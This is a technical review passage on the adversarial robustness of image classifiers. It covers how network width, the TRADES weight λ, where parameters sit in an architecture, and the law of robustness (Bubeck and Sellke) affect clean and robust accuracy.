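These runs also show that a wider network is not necessarily less stable. At λ = 21, the width-10 network had 81.74% clean accuracy, 56.07% robust accuracy and 72.11% stability, beating the width-1 network at λ = 6 on all three measures. Most of the improvement from widening in this experiment had already appeared by width 5. At λ = 12, the width-5 network scored 81.59%, 55.61% and 72.00%, within half a point of the width-10 network on each measure.

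Wu and colleagues did not also train their networks normally, so their results do not show how much clean accuracy was lost to TRADES training. Zagoruyko and Komodakis's figures allow a rough estimate. Their normally trained networks reached 93.15% with WRN-40-1 and 95.83% with WRN-28-10, a rise of 2.7 points, while widening raised the clean accuracy of the TRADES networks by more than 8 points. If Zagoruyko and Komodakis's two networks are fair stand-ins for normally trained 34-layer networks, the loss fell from about 17 points to 11 at λ = 6, and from about 19 to 14 with λ tuned for robust accuracy. In both cases widening removed nearly six points of the loss, which supports the capacity explanation, but more than ten points remained.

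Raising λ with width also helped in other settings, though the gains were smaller under some attacks. In a separate set of attacks at width 10, raising λ from 6 to 18 added 2.1 points of robust accuracy under PGD, 1.4 under FAB, 0.6 under C&W and 0.4 under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 it added 2.5 points under PGD. The best value also depends on the training method. With AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, Wu and colleagues got the highest robust accuracy for WRN-34-10 at λ = 12. Robust accuracy rose from 59.01% at λ = 6 to 59.34%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

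### Width Adjusted Regularization

Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute. One TRADES run of WRN-34-10 took 32 GPU-hours, so trying six values of λ took 192. Researchers had therefore tuned λ on a small network and copied it to a large one, which Wu and colleagues warned against. Their alternative, Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), copies a ratio instead of λ itself.

The method starts with an ordinary search for λ on a very thin network. In their example this had a width factor of 0.5, the search took 18 GPU-hours, and the best weight was 6. They then recorded the ratio of the clean loss to the stability penalty at the end of training, which they call ζ. Here it was 30. Training of the wide network begins with λ = 0, and for each batch the algorithm

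1. attacks the images and computes the clean loss and the penalty;
2. updates the weight by the rule

$$\lambda_t=\max\Big(\lambda_{t-1}+\alpha\Big(\zeta-\frac{L_{\mathrm{clean}}}{L_{\mathrm{penalty}}}\Big),\,0\Big),\qquad \alpha=0.1$$

3. takes a gradient step on the clean loss plus λ_t times the penalty.

Suppose the target ratio is 30 and the clean loss is 20 times the penalty. The penalty is then too large, so λ rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1. At a ratio of 40, λ falls by 1. The rule assumes that the best balance between the two losses is about the same at every width. No theorem supports this, but the results agree with it. WAR ended at weights of 9.12, 14.37 and 16.43 for widths 1, 5 and 10, where the manual search had chosen 9, 12 and 18, and its robust accuracy was within 0.05 points of the manual search's. For WRN-34-10, WAR took 50 GPU-hours, including 18 spent on the thin network, which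 is about a quarter of the time the manual search took. At width 5, it took 38 hours instead of 120.

Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% with WAR, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size and 53.42% and 53.74% for two published networks twice as wide. The first version of the paper lists the same 54.73% for a network trained at a constant λ = 21 and attacked within a budget of 0.031, and 54.28% at the slightly larger budget of 8/255. A larger λ therefore explains the improvement over TRADES better than the automatic adjustment does. With the extra unlabelled images, WAR reached 60.02% on WRN-28-10 and 61.84% on WRN-28-20, so doubling the width still added 1.8 points of robust accuracy when λ could adjust.

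### The √(mH) bound

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for wide networks to be less stable. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, an attacker can increase the loss by at most ε times its largest gradient in the ε-ball. If that gradient grows with width, the penalty can grow too.

To bound the gradient they use the theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes very wide networks whose weights hardly move from their random starting values during training. They consider a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of width m. Its first and last layers stay fixed, and each of the other weight matrices stays within a distance R/√m of its starting point. Their lemma states that, with high probability over the random start, every input x′ in an ℓ2 ball around x satisfies

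$$\|\nabla_{x} L(f(x'),y)\|_2 = O(\sqrt{mH})$$

The proof uses the chain rule to write the gradient as a product of the weight matrices and diagonal 0–1 matrices that record which ReLU units are active. It then splits this product into its value for the untrained network at the clean image and the change caused by training and the perturbation. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) provides bounds for both parts. The first bound is of order √(mH), and the second is smaller as long as R/√m + ε is at most a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. The lemma's dependence on width therefore comes from the random initial weights, not from adversarial training.

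This upper bound shows only that the gradient grows no faster than √m. The gradient could also stay constant or shrink, so the lemma can't establish that wider networks are less stable, although Wu and colleagues present it as doing so. The law of robustness bounds the Lipschitz constant from below, so the two results do not conflict. The lemma's conditions are also far from practice. For a 34-layer network, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the lemma covers only minute perturbations. Gao and colleagues, who supplied the technique, reached a more favourable conclusion about width from the same theory. They proved that adversarial training of a wide enough network converges to a robust classifier, and that fitting the training data robustly requires more capacity than fitting it normally.

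The claim that the gradient grows therefore depends on measurement. At every training step, Wu and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ box by taking the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient among the ten steps of the attack. They plotted this estimate for WideResNets of widths 1, 3, 5 and 10, on a scale from about 50 to 350, and the wider networks generally had larger values. They published only the curves, so readers can't check whether the growth resembles a square root. A maximum over ten points can also miss the largest gradient in the box. The curves support the claim that the wider networks were locally steeper under TRADES, but they don't separate the effect of width from the effect of a λ that was too small for the wide networks.

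### Initialization and training regime

Theory can also support the opposite conclusion about width. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the two views by studying how the effect of width depends on the starting weights and on how far training moves them. They measure the average size of the first-order change in the network's output when a random perturbation from an ℓ2 ball is added to the input. They call this perturbation stability, but a larger value means a less robust network, so "average sensitivity" is a clearer name. It depends on the gradient at typical clean images and does not measure the effect of the worst perturbation in the ball.

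In what theorists call lazy training, the weights barely change. For a network with input dimension d and o outputs, started with the common He initialization (random weights with variance 2/m), Zhu and colleagues bound the average sensitivity per unit of ε by a quantity of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

As m grows, the square root in the first term grows and the exponential shrinks. Their product rises until m = H³/2 and then falls towards zero, so the bound approaches a constant. The bound suggests that width first harms robustness, then helps, then stops mattering. Zhu and colleagues also converted Wu and colleagues' result to the same measure and got a bound that grows as √(mH) without limit. Both upper bounds can hold for the same networks, so they provide little evidence of how robustness actually changes with width.

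Initialization matters most for the effect of depth. With the LeCun initialization, whose variance is 1/m, the bound is multiplied by (√2/2)^(H−2), which divides it by 16 in a ten-layer network. This makes the network more robust, but each layer also weakens the signal, so a deep network is hard to train. With the He and NTK initializations, depth increases the bound.

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, trained normally on MNIST. At all five depths, average sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. ResNets showed the same pattern, but only faintly. In non-lazy training, where the weights move far from their starting values, two-layer networks became steadily less sensitive as they widened. The matching theorem covers only the early part of training and requires the width m to be much larger than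 the square of the number of training images, which for MNIST means billions of units. The starting weights also shrink as the network widens (their standard deviation is 1/m² in the main experiment), so width is not the only thing that changes. Tiny weights make a network's output nearly constant early in training, which may explain its low sensitivity better than its width does.

Zhu and colleagues used neither adversarial training nor an attack, so their results don't contradict the TRADES measurements and may even agree with them. Their formula describes fully connected networks and probably doesn't apply to a 34-layer WideResNet. If it did, the turning point would be at a width of almost 20,000. The widest layers of WRN-34-10 have 640 channels, well inside the range where the formula predicts that extra width hurts.

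Two papers suggest that the length of training can matter as much as width. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) measured class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stability rose with width in four-layer networks, but in eight-layer networks it fell at first. The networks had trained for different numbers of epochs, and longer training enlarges the margins. When networks of every width trained for seven epochs, stability rose across the whole range. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks in a regression problem, stopping training early achieves the best possible rate of adversarial error, while training to the minimum-norm function that fits the data exactly makes the adversarial error diverge.

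### The unit weight in standard adversarial training

Standard adversarial training implicitly fixes λ at 1. Wu and colleagues also varied λ in this method, from 1 to 2. At λ = 1, going from width 1 to width 10 raised robust accuracy from 47.99% to 50.12%, a gain of 2.1 points, as small as the one Mądry and colleagues got from their wider network. With the best λ at each width (1.25, 1.75 and 2, from narrowest to widest), robust accuracy was 49.24%, 54.36% and 55.78%, a gain of 6.5 points. The gain might have been larger with a higher λ, because the best λ for the widest network was the highest they tried.

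Clean accuracy improved with width, by 8.3 points at λ = 1 and by 11.4 points with the tuned weights. The clean-to-robust gap, which had stayed constant under TRADES, grew from 29.3 to 35.5 points at λ = 1 and from 24.8 to 29.6 points with the tuned weights.

Comparing widths at a single λ is therefore a sound way to test what happens when a network is enlarged and the training recipe stays the same. As a test of capacity, the comparison is biased against the larger network's robust accuracy, because it mixes the effect of width with a shift towards clean accuracy. This bias doesn't appear to explain why Mądry and colleagues saw a smaller loss of clean accuracy, but it may well explain why the accompanying gain in robust accuracy was small.

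## Where in the network the parameters are placed

Wu and colleagues multiplied the width of their whole network by one factor, but the three stages of a WideResNet differ greatly in parameter count. In WRN-34-10, each stage has five residual blocks with two convolutional layers per block. Across the stages, the feature maps shrink from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 to 8 × 8, while the channels double from 160 to 320 to 640. Because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, the last stage holds about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters. The three stages need about the same amount of computation, since the later filters are larger but apply at fewer positions.

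### Thinning the last stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, gave each network stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255. They then kept five blocks per stage and changed the width of one stage at a time. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

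| Blocks per stage | Width factor per stage | Parameters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5-5 (depth experiment) | 10-10-10 | 46.2M | 87.06% | 51.43% |
| 9-7-1 | 10-10-10 | 22.2M | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 5-5-5 (width experiment) | 10-10-10 | 46.2M | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-8 | 33.8M | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-6 | 24.1M | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 17.1M | 87.03% | 54.28% |
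| 5-5-5 | 10-10-2 | 12.7M | 86.79% | 53.95% |

The standard WRN-34-10 ranked only 45th of the 125 depth combinations. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million, and among those with about 20 million, robustness varied by up to six points depending on how the blocks were arranged. Reducing the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 removed 63% of the parameters but only about 28% of the computation, and it added 2.2 points of robust accuracy with almost no change in clean accuracy. The robustness gain is well above the 0.6 points separating the two WRN-34-10 results in the table.

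Removing blocks or channels from the first two stages had the opposite effect, lowering clean accuracy, robust accuracy and perturbation stability. The last stage can also become too small. Without it, the network's robust accuracy was two points lower than that of WRN-34-10. With one block per stage-three group and a width factor of 2, robust accuracy returned to about 52%.

Size still mattered once the proportions were right. When Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled the 10-10-4 design from 1.1 to 68.1 million parameters, clean accuracy rose from 80.61% to 88.12% and robust accuracy from 50.90% to 55.35%. Most of the robustness gain came by 4.3 million parameters, where robust accuracy reached 54.07%. That was two points higher than WRN-34-10, which has eleven times as many parameters, but clean accuracy was 84.31%, nearly three points lower than WRN-34-10's. A small network in this family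 could therefore match a large one's robustness, but with lower clean accuracy, much as the capacity explanation predicts.

Their theoretical account is weaker than their measurements. For a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights, they bound the expected Lipschitz constant by

$$L(f_\theta)\le\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j the standard deviation of its weights. A similar product holds for convolutional layers. Narrowing a layer and its neighbour from 10 to 4 multiplies that layer's factor by √0.4, or 0.63, wherever in the network it is, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the last stage. The measured Lipschitz constants do. Narrowing the first stage made its own blocks smoother but not the whole network. Narrowing the second made the whole network smoother without making it more robust. Only in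 the last stage did a smoother network keep its clean accuracy, perhaps, they suggest, because that stage is closest to the output.

They also compared two networks of nearly equal size, WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R, which has width factors of 20, 20 and 8. Under TRADES, WRN-34-R had 86.02% clean and 53.46% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.59% and 51.83% for WRN-34-12. The comparison is not entirely fair, because WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations per image and WRN-34-12 needs only 9.6 billion. Extra computation cannot explain the result for the 10-10-4 network, which used less computation than WRN-34-10.

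### Deep and narrow, or shallow and wide

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, held computation fixed. They trained 343 networks with different depths per stage and 512 with different widths on CIFAR-10. The most robust designs had small last stages, with blocks in the proportion 2 : 2 : 1 and width factors in the proportion 2 : 2.5 : 1.

They reported no substantial correlation between depth or width and robustness. That is fair for width, which had a rank correlation of 0.22 with robustness. But the rank correlation for depth was 0.56, which means the deeper network was also more robust in about 78% of pairs, ignoring ties.

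To combine the two rules, they added the number of blocks in all stages to the sum of the width factors, then varied the blocks' share of this total while holding computation constant. Robustness rose until the share reached about 70% and then fell quickly. WRN-70-16 has 33 blocks and width factors that sum to 48, so its share is 41%. Their design for the same computation has a share of 69%, with 27, 28 and 13 blocks in its three stages and width factors of 10, 14 and 6. With this rule alone and the ordinary WideResNet block, their smallest network was more robust than WRN-70-16, although it had a fourteenth of the parameters and used an eighth of the computation.

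Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that would also fit ImageNet networks, which usually have four stages. They divide the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and average the results over every stage but the last. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, so its ratio is

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\Big)=32$$ After adversarially training randomly sampled designs on ImageNet, they found that the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. They then rebuilt ResNet-50 with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and a ratio of about 9. With 25.8 million parameters instead of 25.7 million, clean accuracy rose from 56.05% to 57.85%, and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255 from 30.59% to 33.87%.

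The two rules use different units but agree more closely than that suggests. Converted to channels, the 27-28-13 design has a ratio of about 11, which is inside the range that Peng and colleagues recommend. WRN-70-16 has a ratio of about 35, and WRN-34-R, at 96, is far outside this range. WRN-34-R's small last stage helped, but the parameters saved there went into very wide early stages. The smallest of the deep, narrow WideResNets was about as robust as WRN-34-R with 3.8 times fewer parameters.

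### What the blocks contain

The arrangement of layers inside a block also affects robustness at constant size. Huang, Lu and colleagues replaced the two 3 × 3 convolutions of the WideResNet block with a bottleneck, in which a 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution processes them and another 1 × 1 convolution expands them again. They split the middle convolution into parallel groups, and within each group they fed the output of one small convolution into the next. They also added squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that rescales each channel according to the image, and put a skip connection around it because the standard form lowered robustness.

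In a network the size of WRN-70-16, the complete block raised robust accuracy under a 40-step C&W attack from 54.52% to 57.78%, and clean accuracy from 85.51% to 86.55%. The parameter count rose only from 267 to 270 million. Chaining the small convolutions contributed the most, adding 1.4 points of robust accuracy.

RobustResNets combine this block with the scaling rule. Trained with TRADES, they compare with WideResNets as follows:

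| Network | Parameters | Operations | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.1 billion | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4 billion | 87.10% | 56.29% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose with about half the parameters and the same computation. RobustResNet-A1 matched the clean accuracy of WRN-70-16, which is fourteen times its size, and was 1.6 points more robust. Enlarging the better design still helped, with A4 gaining 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy over A1.

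Peng and colleagues got larger improvements on ImageNet by adding three changes to their depth-and-width rule: an input layer that shrinks the image less abruptly, squeeze-and-excitation, and a smooth activation function (SiLU) instead of ReLU. With standard adversarial training, these changes raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 63.87% to 70.17% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 from 34.96% to 44.14%, while keeping it at about 26 million parameters. The redesigned ResNet-50 outperformed an ordinary WRN-101-2 with 127 million parameters, which scored 69.30% and 42.00%. Clean accuracy did not always rise on the smaller datasets. For WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the redesign raised robust accuracy by 0.31 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.57 points.

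The two groups disagree about some components. Peng and colleagues found the standard squeeze-and-excitation module helpful, and they attribute the disagreement to a setting that controls how much the module compresses the channels. Strong compression hurt robustness, while mild compression improved it. Smooth activations helped Huang, Lu and colleagues only under their more advanced training recipe. It is therefore risky to credit all of a redesign's gains to where the parameters are placed. On ImageNet, changes to depth and width accounted for 3.3 of the 9.1 points that the full redesign of ResNet-50 gained under PGD at ε = 4/255.

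These comparisons also leave unclear whether redesigning a network reduces the clean accuracy it loses to adversarial training. They show that a redesigned network can be more accurate on clean and attacked images at once, but they include no normally trained versions of the same networks. A better block may raise clean accuracy under normal training too, in which case the loss might be no smaller.

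### Adding capacity during training

All these designs are fixed before training starts, whereas *GRAPE* describes a ResNet-18 that grows during training. It starts with a quarter of the usual channels inside each of its eight blocks and widens one block at a time. Each step multiplies that block's inner width by 4^(1/10), about 1.15, so ten steps restore the block's standard width. The outgoing weights of new channels start at zero, so the network's output doesn't change until training updates those weights.

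To choose a block, the method attacks a batch of images and measures how many independent directions the block's output varies in. It divides this "effective rank" by the current inner width:

$$u_l=\frac{\exp\big(-\sum_i p_{l,i}\log p_{l,i}\big)}{d_l}$$

The p values are the singular values of the block's centred output, scaled to sum to one, and d_l is the inner width. A block whose output varies equally in 40 directions scores 0.63 with 64 inner channels and 0.31 with 128. The block with the highest score grows. Training also includes a stabilization term, based partly on AWP, that favours solutions where the loss is flatter.

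| Training on CIFAR-10 | Operations | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ResNet-18 | 1.000× | 1.000× | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.996× | 0.748× | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Fixed, stabilized | 1.000× | 1.000× | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Growth in fixed order, stabilized | 1.000× | 1.000× | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE (guided growth, stabilized) | 1.009× | 0.786× | 82.43% | 56.94% |

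Most of GRAPE's 5.2-point gain in robust accuracy over the plain fixed network comes from stabilizing training, not from capacity. Stabilizing the fixed network adds 4.35 points, growing the blocks in a fixed order adds 0.47, and choosing which blocks to grow by score adds another 0.42. GRAPE's clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower than the plain fixed network's. Compared with the stabilized network, GRAPE has 0.7 points higher clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher robust accuracy, with 21% fewer parameters.

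The fixed-order run is the best test of the capacity explanation because it ends with the same architecture as the fixed ResNet-18. Any difference must come from how training reached the solution, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with a gradually increasing ε. But a half-point difference on one dataset under PGD is weak evidence, and the paper leaves tests with AutoAttack and larger networks to future work. "Matched compute" here means the compute needed to run the finished network, not to train it.

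### More data and longer training

Better parameter placement might matter less when a network has plenty of data and time to train. Several designs have been tested under both lighter and heavier training, with some of the results in the longer 2022 version of *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. The gains below are in percentage points on CIFAR-10. "Redesigned" refers to the networks of Peng and colleagues.

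| Comparison | Training | Clean gain | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R over WRN-34-12 | TRADES, 100 epochs | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| | RST, 500,000 extra images, 400 epochs | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| RobustResNet-A4 over WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 1.59 | 3.49 |
| | Advanced recipe with stronger augmentation | not given | 1.03 |
| Redesigned over ordinary WRN-70-16 | Standard adversarial training | 0.46 | 1.94 |
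| | 1 million generated images | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| | 50 million generated images | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Redesigned over ordinary WRN-28-10 | Standard adversarial training | 0.08 | 3.51 |
| | 1 million generated images | 0.71 | 3.45 |

The objection looks right for large networks, although the table overstates it a little. In some rows, the training loss changes along with the data, and with standard adversarial training instead of TRADES, WRN-34-R led by only 0.85 points to begin with. Gains in points also tend to shrink as fewer errors remain. Redesigning WRN-70-16 removed 3.9% of its errors under attack with no generated images, 3.7% with one million and 1.3% with 50 million, so by this measure the advantage clearly shrank only with 50 million. Under 20-step PGD, the advantage did not shrink even with 50 million images, and the redesigned network led by 1.39 points, though AutoAttack is the more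 reliable test.

Smaller networks still benefited from the redesign when trained with a million generated images. The gain for WRN-28-10 barely changed, and the gain for WRN-34-12 grew from 2.4 to 2.9 points. With that much data, the redesigned WRN-28-10 reached 65.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 65.02% of an ordinary WRN-70-16 seven times its size, but its clean accuracy was half a point lower. Peng and colleagues used the 50-million-image recipe only on their largest network, so their results do not show whether small networks would also lose the benefit at that scale.

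## The law of robustness: why a smooth fit needs many more parameters

Redesigned networks get more robustness out of the same number of parameters, but the law of robustness, a theorem from 2021, limits how far design can replace size. Fitting n noisy examples takes roughly n parameters, while fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd, where d is the number of input values per example. The theorem covers every function that a given number of parameters can describe, whatever the architecture or training method.

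The law came out of research on adversarial examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022), Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and colleagues were trying to prove theorems about robustness in 2019 when they noticed a connection with network size.

### One neuron per data point

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, first stated the law as a conjecture about networks with a single hidden layer of m neurons:

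$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x+b_\ell)$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the d inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function ψ, such as the ReLU. The network adds up the results with weights a_ℓ. The data in the conjecture are pure noise: the n inputs are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and a coin toss decides whether each label is +1 or −1. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all n labels satisfies

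$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant for ordinary (ℓ2) distance and c is a fixed positive number.

Each neuron has d weights, so a network with about n/d neurons has about n weights, which is enough to memorize the labels. At that size the bound is of order √d. It falls to a constant only when the number of neurons, m, reaches n, so a smooth fit needs d times as many neurons as memorizing the labels does. A network with m neurons has p ≈ md parameters, so the conjectured bound can be written as √(nd/p), the form used in the later theorem.

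One neuron per data point is enough for a smooth fit. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost at right angles to each other, so the small cap of points x with x_i·x ≥ 0.9 contains x_i and no other data point. The neuron 10·ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9) is zero outside this cap and rises to 1 at x_i. Adding n of these neurons, each multiplied by its label, fits the dataset with a Lipschitz constant of 10. According to the conjecture, a much smaller network cannot fit the data this smoothly.

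Bubeck and colleagues also conjectured that networks of intermediate size can achieve a Lipschitz constant of √(n/m). Their construction, in which each neuron handles a group of n/m points with the same label, achieved only n/m, up to a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 points and 1,000 neurons, ignoring that factor, the constant is about 10 under their construction and about 3 under the conjecture.

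They proved the lower bound only in special cases, including datasets with about as many points as dimensions. They also proved it for a cruder quantity, the product of the norms of the two layers' weights. If ψ has slope at most 1, this product is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, but it can be much larger, so a lower bound on it doesn't rule out a smooth function.

Their experiments followed the predicted pattern. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on between 100 and 2,000 random points and kept the networks that memorized the labels. They estimated the Lipschitz constant by the largest gradient at 1,000 new random points, and this estimate grew linearly with √(n/m). They then fixed n at 10,000 and varied d from 10 to 5,000. With n neurons the largest gradient stayed roughly constant, while with 10n/d neurons it grew in proportion to √d. These results support the conjecture less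 strongly than they appear to, because they describe the networks that ordinary training finds, while the conjecture is about the smoothest network that exists.

### The theorem for general models

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a law of this kind for almost any family of functions with p parameters, including deep networks. The data are n independent examples (x_i, y_i), where x_i has d values and y_i lies between −1 and 1. The labels must contain some noise, measured by

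$$\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the average variance that remains in the label once the input is known. If the true labels are ±1 and an error flips 5% of them at random, σ² is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. No model can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, but a model can get below it on its training data by memorizing the errors. The theorem concerns models that do so by a margin ε, which has nothing to do with the attacker's budget of the same name. With high probability, every function f in the family satisfies

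$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Ω̃ means "at least of this order, ignoring constants and logarithms". A model that fits every label exactly has ε = σ², so the factor ε/σ equals σ, which is 1 for coin-toss labels and 0.44 when 5% of labels are wrong. The conference version of the paper had ε in place of ε/σ. Since σ is at most 1 here, the later version is at least as strong.

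The lower bound on model size requires the assumption that the labels are noisy. Without noise, the labels might follow a simple smooth rule that a tiny model could represent exactly.

The theorem also requires that small changes in the parameters change the function only slightly, and that no parameter exceeds some fixed power of n and d. Networks with weights of ordinary size meet these conditions. The 2020 conjecture put no limit on the weights, so the theorem does not settle it. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) resolved the conjecture for bounded weights a few months before this theorem, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the unrestricted case. Bubeck and Sellke proved that some limit on the weights is necessary for networks with three or more layers.

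Gao and colleagues had earlier shown that nd also appears in a bound on VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity. If a family of functions can robustly fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n inputs, its VC dimension must be of order nd. Their result requires the family to fit even the worst-case dataset and labelling, while Bubeck and Sellke's bound already applies to a single random dataset.

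### Isoperimetry

The last assumption concerns the distribution of the inputs. It satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

A smooth function of very many variables takes a value close to its average on almost every input. For example, the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that ranges from −1 to 1, but its typical size at a random point is only 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 784.

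The name "isoperimetry" comes from geometry, where an isoperimetric inequality limits the volume of a set by its surface area. In high dimensions, a set that fills half of a sphere has so much boundary that the points within a short distance of the set make up nearly the whole sphere. A smooth function changes little over a short distance, so it cannot take very different values on large parts of the sphere.

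With d = 784 and c = 1, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its average by at least 0.5 with probability at most 2e⁻⁹⁸. For a Lipschitz constant of √784 = 28, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.76, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. *The Price of Robustness* makes the general point that isoperimetry improves on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the function is bounded, as long as the Lipschitz constant is below √(d/c).

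Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional Gaussians, for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and for certain positively curved surfaces. It fails for a dataset with two distant clusters, because a smooth function can be +1 on one and −1 on the other. Photographs of different classes might well form such clusters. The theorem therefore allows mixtures of distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry, provided there are far fewer distributions than examples.

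No one has proved that photographs satisfy even this weaker condition. Bubeck and Sellke could get a bound of order n√d/p under another weaker assumption, a Poincaré inequality. That bound drops to 1 at n√d parameters instead of nd. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) seeks such laws without assuming isoperimetry.

### Why one smooth function rarely fits random labels

Earlier proof attempts tried to measure the size of the whole set of two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke instead started from one fixed function and asked how likely it is to fit random data. Their argument runs as follows for an exact fit to coin-toss labels, with constants left out.

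1. Choose a function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Isoperimetry concentrates its values around one average, and that average is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. For one of the two labels, the probability that f takes that value at a random input is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n examples carry the unlikely label, and the examples are independent. The probabilities multiply, so f fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).
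3. Now take N such functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), which is exp(log N − nd/L²). This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. A family with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid barely changes any of them. With K grid values per parameter, N is K^p and log N is p log K. When the weights are bounded, log K is only a logarithmic factor, so log N is roughly p.

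A fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

For 60,000 examples with 784 inputs each, nd is about 47 million. A single function with Lipschitz constant 1 fits random labels with probability around e^(−47 million), so a family needs about 47 million parameters to contain enough functions for one of them to fit. The fourth step also needs a limit on the weights, because a single parameter with unlimited digits could encode all the labels, and K would then have no bound.

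When labels are only partly random, we can write each as y_i = g(x_i) + z_i, where g(x) is the average label for input x and z_i is the noise. Expanding the squared error shows that, except in rare samples, the error of f can be below σ² − ε only if f correlates with the noise, with the average of f(x_i)z_i at least ε/4. For a fixed smooth function, each product (f(x_i) − E f)z_i is about σL/√d in size with a random sign, so the average over n examples is about σL/√(nd). Among e^p functions, the largest average is about √p times this typical value. Requiring that largest average, σL√p/√(nd), to reach ε gives the bound in the theorem.

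A smooth fit needs extra parameters because concentration of measure leaves each smooth function with so little variation to match the labels. Quanta Magazine's account instead attributes the need to the wide spacing of random points on a sphere, but that spacing is what makes a smooth fit possible.

### A smooth fit with nd parameters

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters are enough. They place a bump on every data point:

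$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)\,y_i$$

The function g equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly to 0 by distance 1. Random points on the unit sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so at each data point only that point's bump is nonzero and f returns the right label. If g is instead a tent that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/2, the tents do not overlap and f has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Describing f takes d coordinates and one label for each point, or n(d + 1) numbers.

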